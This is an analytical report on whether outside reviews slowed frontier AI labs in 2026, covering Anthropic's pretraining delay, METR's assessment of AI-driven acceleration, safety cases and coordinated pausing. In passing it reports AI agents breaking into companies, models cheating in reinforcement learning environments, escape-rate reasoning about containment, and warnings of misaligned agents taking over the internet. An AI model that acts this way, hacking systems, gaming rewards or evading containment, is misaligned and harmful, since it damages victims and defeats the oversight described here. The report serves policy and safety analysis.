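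Anthropic's staffing changes suggest that the slowdown is more than a change of dates. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that they come from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. A hundred people are about 2% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, but a much larger share of the teams that build new models. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post stressed this loss of staff, which would be hard to explain as part of an ordinary training cycle.

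Some of the work also changes how Anthropic will train models. The company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar ones. It is improving its training data and reinforcement learning environments. Before using a major algorithm change in training, it now also assesses whether the change would make models less safe or harder to monitor. This review happens early enough to affect a training run, although Anthropic carries it out itself.

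Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise doesn't show that investors thought the delay was harmless, because the prospectus had already disclosed it. The critical blog techtrenches.dev adds that funds tracking MSCI's global indexes had to buy the stock that day.

### A 14-day wait before a model helps build its successor

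The essay also introduced a rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and other safety problems is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants a law requiring a much longer wait.

Suppose Anthropic finishes training a model on 1 March. Until 15 March, its engineers could use the model to look for holes in the company's security or to test a filter, but not to write faster training code for the next model. They could still use the previous model for that, so they would lose only the advantage of the new one. If the new model would make researchers 10% faster than the old one, two weeks without it would set them back a little over one day. If it would make them twice as fast, they would lose a week. The rule therefore causes a longer delay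 as models become better at research, which is when its backers most want to slow development.

The exemption could be difficult to apply. If the new model finds a flaw that lets models cheat in a reinforcement learning environment, fixing the flaw makes the next model more honest. It also makes training more effective, because the next model no longer spends part of it learning to cheat. Anthropic could reasonably describe this work as either safety work or capabilities research.

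The required wait ends after 14 days, whatever anyone has found. It gives reviewers some time with the model before it starts to speed up research, and an alarming result during the wait might persuade Anthropic to extend it. But the rule doesn't require a review, and Anthropic gives outside reviewers more than 14 days to comment on a risk report.

### Can outsiders check that training stopped?

Outsiders learned of most of these pauses from the companies, sometimes after the pauses had ended. The incidents that lead to pauses can also stay hidden for months. Google disclosed on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May.

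The pretraining delay is especially hard to check. techtrenches.dev argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The blog's author still believes the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus statement is the best public evidence that the delay is real, and it supports the claim that Anthropic put off a run for more than a month, but not any later promise about January.

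Embedded evaluators could provide better evidence. METR's staff at Anthropic could probably see whether pretraining had started and, with suitable logs, check whether anyone had used a new model for forbidden research during the 14 days. Anthropic would have to let them publish their findings, and it has treated details of its training as commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz argues that the labs' promise of employee-like access has already fallen short because they have intellectual property to hide. OpenAI does not appear to have resident evaluators, so checking its pauses would depend on visitors or whistleblowers.

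A lab can also make a pause easier to verify by announcing it in advance, with a start date and a condition that outsiders can test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. He also said the companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls, which he wanted them to build during the pauses. OpenAI's September incident supports his view that these controls are lacking.

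### Safety cases before training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that a safety case should precede a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the use of safety cases to safety-critical industries. Most discussion of them concerns finished systems that a company wants to deploy, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should also be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, and it counts training as development.

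The proposal would require a lab to present a safety case with evidence of safety before it began training, whereas under a capability threshold the lab may continue until it has evidence of danger. If training depended on an accepted safety case, a criticism like the one METR made in May of Anthropic's argument about automated research could delay a training run.

Such a case is hard to make for a model that does not exist yet. The lab can't argue convincingly that the model will lack dangerous abilities, because the training run is meant to make it more capable. The lab also can't test the model's behaviour, although smaller runs like those OpenAI did in August give some indication of it. The case would therefore have to rely mainly on containment: what the model could reach if it misbehaved, how soon someone would notice, and whether staff could stop it.

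Containment tests can't prove much by themselves. If a lab's best current model tries 200 times to escape from the planned training environment and fails every time, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 1.5% per attempt. At that rate, a million attempts during training would lead to about 15,000 escapes, and the new model might be better at escaping than the old one. A lab could make a much stronger argument by having no connection for the model to exploit. OpenAI did roughly this when it cut off internet access before it resumed training in the autumn.

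The developer would also write the safety case and choose the evidence. Mowshowitz worries that no mandatory risk report could be made very difficult for a company such as xAI or Meta to game, and a safety case would have the same weakness unless an outsider could reject it. A proper outside review would take time. METR's review of Anthropic's models as of 15 July came out almost 16 weeks after that date, including the time Anthropic took to write its own report. A wait that long before each training run would probably be longer than any pause so far.

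## Has capability risen more slowly while the reviews were under way?

None of the main measures shows that capability grew more slowly in 2026. At Anthropic, which has given outside reviewers the most access, capability appears to have grown about twice as fast as before, according to an assessment METR published on 5 November. Because the assessment was about the pace of development, it is also a good test of whether an alarming finding changes what a lab does.

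### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. According to METR's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, records of its gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures on computing power and headcount, and staff surveys about how much AI helped. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it thought too sensitive.

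METR had reason to expect a modest result, because research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and AI progress has depended heavily on adding computing power. A lab would need a very large increase in something else to double its pace without adding chips faster than before.

The main evidence METR could publish is that Anthropic's scores on its own capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to METR's statement in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic's models improved about as much in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out,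 and almost every version still showed the rate roughly doubling.

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the project staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and some of the team disagreed. The judgement covers only "well-specified" tasks, such as a coding problem with a right answer, because testers can grade those easily.

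A translation of METR's summary, uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists ways the estimate could be wrong. It would be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast, or if progress on messier work has sped up less than progress on the tests. It would be too low if growth has picked up again recently, or if the index misses gains that matter in practice. Mathematics may be an example of such missed gains, as METR points out that scores on maths tests have not accelerated much even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

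### What sped Anthropic up

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, mostly by assisting human researchers. It thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It ruled out the simplest explanation, that Anthropic had started adding training chips faster than before.

The timing supports a large role for AI, because the line steepens at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. The interviews also support this. One researcher told METR that the team was finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The Indian Express reports that in informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. They had reported about half that a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

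Those answers are weak evidence of the size of the effect. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR warned that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. But a 12-fold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be true. If AI made half of the company's research work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast, because the unchanged half would take up most of the time.

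Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, attributes part of the rise in scores to Claude Mythos's training run, which was much larger than those of earlier models. Larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. Once Ord allows for that jump, Anthropic still sped up, but the scores rise only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were never METR's main evidence and only appear to be because Anthropic redacted the rest. This is a fair defence of METR, but readers can't check the redacted evidence.

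The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited in the technology writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding on chips doesn't refute theirs, since a lab can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Their analysis doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI.

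### The evidence Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic left the main conclusions about risk intact, but its redactions include a detailed description of the data, the analysis of possible bottlenecks, most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, and forecasts of future models' performance.

The redactions weaken some of METR's conclusions more than others. The doubling in pace is the least affected, because outsiders can check part of it. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tested it against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. The 80% figure is much harder to assess. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers were very unsure how to combine them, so another group with the same files might have arrived at a different share.

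METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times as Anthropic supplied more information. This finding is the hardest for outsiders to judge, because they can't tell what changed METR's view or whether more information might have changed it again.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who replied to METR, accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. In the statement ETV Bharat carried, he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give other labs "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a good reason to hide training methods but a weaker one to hide forecasts, at least if they are only expected scores, because a rival could learn little from a score about how to build the model.

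### Did the rest of the industry slow down?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic modelled its own, tracks public models from all the leading labs. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch measured for the leading models since September 2024. On this index, progress in public models neither slowed nor doubled in pace.

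Both this and METR's result can be true, because a lab that starts behind can improve twice as fast as before while the best model in the industry improves at its usual rate. METR found a smaller speed-up when it compared Anthropic with its competitors instead of with its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. Epoch also can't score unreleased models, and METR relied on three of those at Anthropic.

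It is also too early for the index to show any effect of the pauses in training. OpenAI had finished most of the work on GPT-6 Astra before its first pause, and Anthropic's delayed pretraining run will not produce a model until well into 2027.

METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, are no longer reliable for the best models. In January METR estimated that the time horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by other groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, put the doubling time at a little over four months. The difference doesn't show a slowdown, because the groups used different models and success rates, and METR corrected its method in March, which lowered some recent results by up to 20%. By May, shortly before the labs began to pause, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 16 hours, the limit of what METR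 can measure reliably. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers only public models.

Naam thinks these benchmarks were misleading. In data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work, AI completes 80% of tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for tasks that were unclear or impossible. Estimates based on benchmark scores are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the gap is expected, since METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled person, and a specialist may need a tenth of the time. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had predicted.

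OpenAI paused some of its training during those months, but the data don't establish that the pauses caused the slow growth, and Naam doesn't claim they did. Growth can fall short of a forecast without slowing down. The figure also depends on which tasks researchers give the models, and they may choose harder or vaguer ones as the models improve.

### How much progress does a six-week stop cost?

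If time horizons double every four months, a lab that stopped all progress for six weeks would lose about a third of a doubling. A model that would have had a 16-hour horizon on a given day would instead have one of about 12.6 hours, and the lab would reach 16 hours six weeks late.

A lab that has sped up to twice its old rate makes two years of old-rate progress in a year. If it makes the same six-week stop, it works 46 weeks out of 52 and still makes about 1.8 years of old-rate progress. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of Anthropic's pace and shows how long the company would have to stop each year to return to its old rate.

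| Pace compared with the old rate | Source of the estimate | Old-rate progress in a year with a six-week stop | Stop needed to return to the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Low figure METR would not find surprising | 1.2 years | 12 weeks a year |
| 1.4 times | Ord's reading of the index | 1.2 years | 15 weeks a year |
| 2 times | METR's judgement | 1.8 years | 26 weeks a year |
| 3 times | High figure METR would not find surprising | 2.7 years | 35 weeks a year |

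A six-week stop would not cancel the speed-up even on the lowest estimate. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's delay "very substantial", because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, since six weeks can take away much of a company's lead over a rival while barely changing how soon the world has to deal with more dangerous models.

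Both calculations overstate how much the delay slowed Anthropic, because they assume that the lab stops all work on improving its models, whereas Anthropic put off only pretraining. The delayed run can also use whatever Anthropic's researchers discover in the meantime. The share of Anthropic's progress that depended on pretraining in those six weeks isn't public, but if it was a third, the delay would have set the lab back by about two weeks, or a ninth of a doubling.

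Other measures may slow a lab more than their length suggests. If a lab runs at twice its old rate and AI provides 80% of the increase, it would run at only 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Banning staff from using AI for six weeks would then set the lab back about two and a half weeks at its current pace, even if every training run finished on time. Anthropic has also moved senior researchers to security work, which could slow the lab for longer than the pause in pretraining lasts.

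### Did the speed-up cross Anthropic's own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a threshold if automated research is plausibly a main cause. In August, before METR published its November findings, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

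METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". The 0.03 gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so nearly the same evidence supports both descriptions, but readers would take "less than two" as reassurance and "roughly two" as a warning. METR called it plausible in its review that July's models had crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

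By November the evidence covered newer models. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' project. She compared their report with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold.

Her reading is reasonable, but METR's figures don't settle the matter. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy's test also depends on how fast the company would be going without much help from AI. If Anthropic is running at twice that average and would be running at 1.2 times without AI, AI has made it about 1.7 times as fast, which is short of the doubling the test requires. If the true pace is three times the old average, the same method gives a factor of about 2.1, which passes. The answer depends on numbers that METR considers very uncertain.

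Under Anthropic's policy, the company can also meet the threshold by expecting a doubling before it has observed one. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that benchmark scores lag behind research, so a lab that waits for them to prove an acceleration may act too late. On 10 November, in an amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about where the company's research is heading.

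### What Anthropic did after METR's report

Anthropic's position changed within two weeks, but some of the change came before METR published.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | METR faults Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking a large acceleration short of full automation |
| August | Anthropic tells the public that the acceleration is less than twofold |
| 26 October | In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that it may notice an acceleration only afterwards, and discloses the pretraining delay |
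| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened to it, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November | Anthropic announces that it has met the threshold |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the 14-day wait before a new model helps build its successor |

METR probably had some influence on what Anthropic disclosed. In May it had recommended that Anthropic report better early indicators of AI progress, and the August report discussed leading indicators. By the time of the first amendment, METR had finished its investigation, and its staff had met regularly with two of the company's specialists on the subject. But Anthropic's own data were also pointing to a speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that the company had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in September, in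 the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and a company that leaves a known risk out of its prospectus can be sued. That may have been a stronger reason to announce the result than METR's report.

Anthropic told investors about the threshold before it explained the decision to anyone else. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom by 12 November. Anthropic didn't specify in the amended prospectus which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. It also disclosed the decision before publishing its own analysis of its pace, which was supposed to support the decision. McCandlish, who is also the Responsible Scaling Officer, had promised on 5 November to publish that analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its policy.

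An effect on the pace itself is harder to find. Anthropic released two models four days after METR's report, and it had disclosed the delay to pretraining before the report came out. The 14-day wait most closely matches what METR found, since it interrupts the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. But Amodei had been warning about that loop since September, so he knew about it independently of METR.

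Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to slow down either. Its policy calls for closer monitoring ("eyes on everything"), in which the company would record its critical AI development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of alignment, and internal testing meant to find more jailbreaks than outside bug hunters do. These measures could slow research a little, but their purpose is to keep people inside the company from losing track of what its AI systems are doing.

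The policy promises to delay development only if Anthropic has a clear lead, which would be hard to show if American labs are as close as Amodei thinks. In its filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

### Why no trend can show the pace without reviews

Reviews could have slowed Anthropic even if its pace doubled. Suppose the lab would have run at 2.2 times its old rate without reviews, but ran at twice that rate because staff spent time answering evaluators and fixing the problems they found. The reviews would then have slowed it by about 9%, and the published trend would still show a doubling. The speed-up from AI is so much larger than any likely effect of reviews that it would hide that effect.

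A slowdown would be just as ambiguous. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* considers the possibility that recent gains came mainly from rapid growth in reinforcement learning, which labs might be able to sustain for only about another year. If so, progress would slow when that growth ended, whether or not anyone was reviewing the labs, and someone who looked only at the trend might attribute the slowdown to the reviews.

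It is hard to tell whether reviews have slowed capability growth, because there is no good comparison group. All the leading labs undergo some kind of review, and they all responded to the same wave of incidents in 2026. A lab that admits fewer outsiders, such as xAI, also has different staff, chips and money, so a difference in pace would be weak evidence about the effect of reviews. Comparing a lab with its own past is no better, because the use of AI in research grew over the same months as the reviews did.

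The forecasts that Anthropic redacted might partly solve this problem. If a lab gave evaluators its expected scores and completion dates before a pause, and the evaluators later published how far the results fell short, outsiders would at least know whether the model arrived later or weaker than planned. But a failed experiment or a late shipment of chips could also cause a shortfall, and forecasts made while reviews were under way would already account for any slowdown the lab expected from the reviews.

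## Why do labs act on some findings and not on others?

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Anthropic released two more models four days later. Labs usually justify not slowing down by saying that their rivals would not slow down with them.

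### Competition as a game

In this example, two labs must each decide whether to slow down for a year or keep racing. The table shows one lab's payoffs, where higher is better, and its rival's payoffs are the same. The numbers are invented, but their order follows how the labs themselves describe the problem.

| The lab's choice | If the rival slows down | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
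| Race | 3 | 2 |

Two competing labs do best if both slow down, because neither loses ground and the technology is safer. A lab that races against a slower rival wins customers but faces more risk. A lab that slows down alone does worst, because it loses its position and the rival builds the dangerous system anyway.

If a lab thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so the lab should slow down only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two labs that would both prefer to slow down can end up racing because neither trusts the other enough. The problem gets worse with more labs. If a lab has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all four do is about 66%, just below the two-thirds threshold.

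Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a game in which a lab gains more by racing against a slower rival than by slowing down too, so it races whatever the rival does. In that case, evaluators inside the labs could only record that both were racing, and someone would have to penalize racing to stop it. If each lab instead preferred to slow down when its rival did, evaluators could solve the problem by confirming to each lab that the other had slowed down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind talk as if they have this preference, since all three have said they would support a joint pause, but nobody has tested whether they do.

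The leading labs are close enough together for the argument about competition to have some force. techtrenches.dev quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. Rivals also keep working while a lab waits. In mid-October, while OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models with tools, Meta released two models that Zuckerberg said had reached the frontier. The testing firm Vals ranked one of them, Muse Wonder, first on cybersecurity tasks. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues that a slowdown is only as effective as its weakest link, and Zuckerberg has refused to join one. His refusal mattered less a month earlier, because Meta was further behind.

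Several labs slowed down alone in 2026, although on these payoffs none should have. Anthropic held back Mythos and later put off a pretraining run, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Zuckerberg says Meta delayed Muse for several months without asking anyone else to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Meta much, as its Muse assistant reached the top of Apple's App Store when it came out in September.

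One explanation is that labs can choose how long to slow down. A lab with a four-month lead can give up six weeks and still be ahead. Amodei applied this reasoning to countries in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), he argued that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, so he wanted to keep advanced chips out of China to preserve that lead. Although competition is a good reason to doubt that one lab will stop for a year, it does little to justify refusing to wait a few weeks.

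### The "Race to the Top"

A lab may also gain from being careful alone, which the zero in the table leaves out. In Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory, a lab shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good press pushes other labs to adopt it. Other labs can also use the safety techniques it publishes. Amodei accepts that competition also pushes labs to cut corners, but thinks the Race to the Top is a powerful counterweight.

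His most specific evidence is about hiring. He says many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but it rests on his word. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that candidates may cite the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Rivals might still adopt the practice.

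Staff can also pressure a lab by leaving. Days before Amodei's September essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Amodei agreed with nearly all of Coxon's diagnosis but did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. Amodei said the Hugging Face attack and the speed of AI progress had changed his mind. Coxon may have affected the essay's timing, but there is no good evidence that he affected how fast Anthropic trained its models.

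The evidence on customers and investors is weaker, and Amodei himself claims only that customers "sometimes" have a similar effect. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, and investors still valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026. But they didn't punish it for dropping its promise to pause either. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an earlier techtrenches.dev post, reports that the company was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise in 2023 and $380 billion when it dropped it in February 2026. Its valuation then more than doubled in three months. The post doesn't claim a causal link, but the figures suggest that investors cared much more about growth than about the promise.

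The best evidence that rivals copy one another is that OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Musk replied to Amodei only that "Dario is right", which did not commit xAI to anything. Even Zuckerberg, while rejecting a joint slowdown, called the use of independent evaluators "industry best practice". But OpenAI has been slow to put its promise into practice. Admitting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, and the four leading American labs have all weakened their pledges to pause.

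Amodei concedes that his strategy has a tension, since a lab that leads has more influence on the others but also makes the whole field go faster. Mowshowitz thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration, because Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its precautions, which he considers woefully inadequate. He adds that by Amodei's own account a lab can set a good example from second place. Amodei replies that the example works less well from there, but he hasn't shown how much less, and whether Anthropic needs to lead depends on that.

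### Are the slowdown announcements cheap?

Some critics think the labs' warnings are marketing. The blog techtrenches.dev notes that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and that Amodei's essay announcing the pretraining delay followed 11 days later. His September essay came 10 days before the company launched Claude Opus 5.5. The blog's author finds a product launch or fundraising event near every such warning this year, though he says he can't prove the timing was deliberate.

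The dates alone are weak evidence, because the labs launch products and raise money so often. If a lab has ten such events spread evenly over a year, 63% of days fall within 11 days of one, so an essay published on a random day would probably look well timed.

The blog makes a better argument about what labs give up. Anthropic released its products on schedule but delayed a training run that outsiders can't see. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other labs to promise the same. The statement gave no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement, so OpenAI didn't have to give up anything that day.

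Some of the labs' other decisions look more expensive. Altman said in September that he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, according to WVIA's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). OpenAI could still raise money privately, so the delay probably cost it less than it would a company that needed the cash from a listing.

According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, David Sacks, who still advises the White House on technology, thinks Amodei's call smacks of "regulatory capture", in which established companies seek rules that hold back newer ones. He had accused an Anthropic co-founder of the same thing a year earlier. In response to that earlier accusation, Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders were sincere. Both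 men could be right, since a company can believe in a rule that also protects it. We also can't tell from its leaders' sincerity how much revenue a lab will give up when a review goes badly.

### The case that no slowdown is needed

Zuckerberg thinks each lab already has enough reason to be careful, because users won't want agents that ignore their instructions and a company whose AI causes harm faces lawsuits. Sacks told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. He added that product liability gave them a selfish reason to slow down.

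The threat of being sued works best as an incentive when a court can trace the harm to one company and that company can afford to pay for it. Amodei estimated in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a lab worth $300 billion caused $900 billion of damage, it could pay for at most a third, so the threat of being sued would give it only part of the incentive it should have. If a lab permanently lost control of a system, there might be nobody left who was able to sue.

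Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants America to develop AI "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He also says companies shouldn't ship unsafe products, and he regards safety as an engineering problem. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that a few weeks earlier he had said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By mid-September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Stocks slipped on the first trading day after Amodei's September essay because investors feared a slower buildout, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). Anthropic has its own interest in looking responsible, but neither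 company's interest makes Huang or Amodei wrong.

President Trump objects to limits on AI because of China. He called the campaign for them a "SICK conspiracy" that only China was happy about, and repeated that "whoever wins AI, wins". But China's state-run Global Times also objected, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to keep China out of AI governance and preserve American dominance, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Governments could discourage labs from racing by penalising those that do. If both governments see a slowdown as helping the other side, though, each lab has less reason to believe that its rivals will join one.

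### Did the scorecards change anything?

Some companies seem to have shared more information because of the Future of Life Institute's grades. The institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) shows that OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) were the only three of seven companies to answer its survey in summer 2025. Five of eight answered that winter, and five of nine in 2026. By then Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had joined, but xAI had dropped out. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute and so is not a neutral witness, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". A company can also raise its grade by answering the survey without becoming any safer.

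Poor grades have been much less effective at producing safety frameworks. DeepSeek and Zhipu both failed the summer 2025 index, and a year later neither had published a full framework. The institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gives one reason: Chinese companies rely more on government regulation than on their own policies. The five big American labs did publish or update fuller frameworks before the 2026 index, but the institute connects these changes to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. The grades may have influenced the content of the frameworks but probably had less influence on their timing.

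Meta is the best candidate for a company that responded to a bad grade, since its grade rose after it published a more detailed framework. But it had other reasons to improve, because it also faced the legal deadlines and was trying to catch up with its rivals. The legal explanation doesn't fit Mistral, which operates under European law and still had no full framework. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, since their customers choose their own safety controls. A company can dispute a grade in this way much more easily than it could dispute that its agents had broken into another company.

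Journalists have sometimes had more effect than graders. By summer 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after the press revealed that the policy severely restricted what employees could say about the company. OpenAI had to defend a specific clause to its own staff, whereas a company that gets a low governance grade can decide what to fix, if anything.

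### Pausing together after a finding

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way for one lab to act on a finding without falling behind the others. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and similar models, stops releasing them, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related research papers.
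3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume the paused work only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

A pause would start only after a finding, unlike a general moratorium. Under such a pause, OpenAI's early evidence in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity could have stopped similar work at Anthropic, Google and Meta. Instead, Anthropic launched new models on 1 September, two days before Astra came out.

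Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree on the conditions for a pause. In the third, a single auditor tests all their models, and they agree to stop if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires them to test and pause. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a model must be to fail, and how similar two models must be for a failure in one to stop work on the other. Labs would probably fight hardest over these questions. A lab that was behind might want a broad definition of "similar", because a pause would set it back less than the leaders.

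Antitrust law is the main legal obstacle to a joint pause. Competitors generally may not agree to hold back products, because this harms customers, and a court might see a joint pause as that kind of agreement. Amodei's plan for labs in democratic countries to set common limits has the same problem, and he wants the American government to grant an exemption. Alaga and Schuett suggest a partial workaround, in which an auditor tests several companies' models and has a contract with each that lets it warn the others, so the companies would not have to discuss their plans with one another. This would probably reduce the legal risk but not remove it, because the companies would still have agreed, through the auditor, to stop.

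METR is the closest thing to such an auditor. It tested the internal models of four companies in early 2026, but the exercise did not require any company to pause. Support for pausing predates the scheme. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though the experts did not have to say which lab should pause first.

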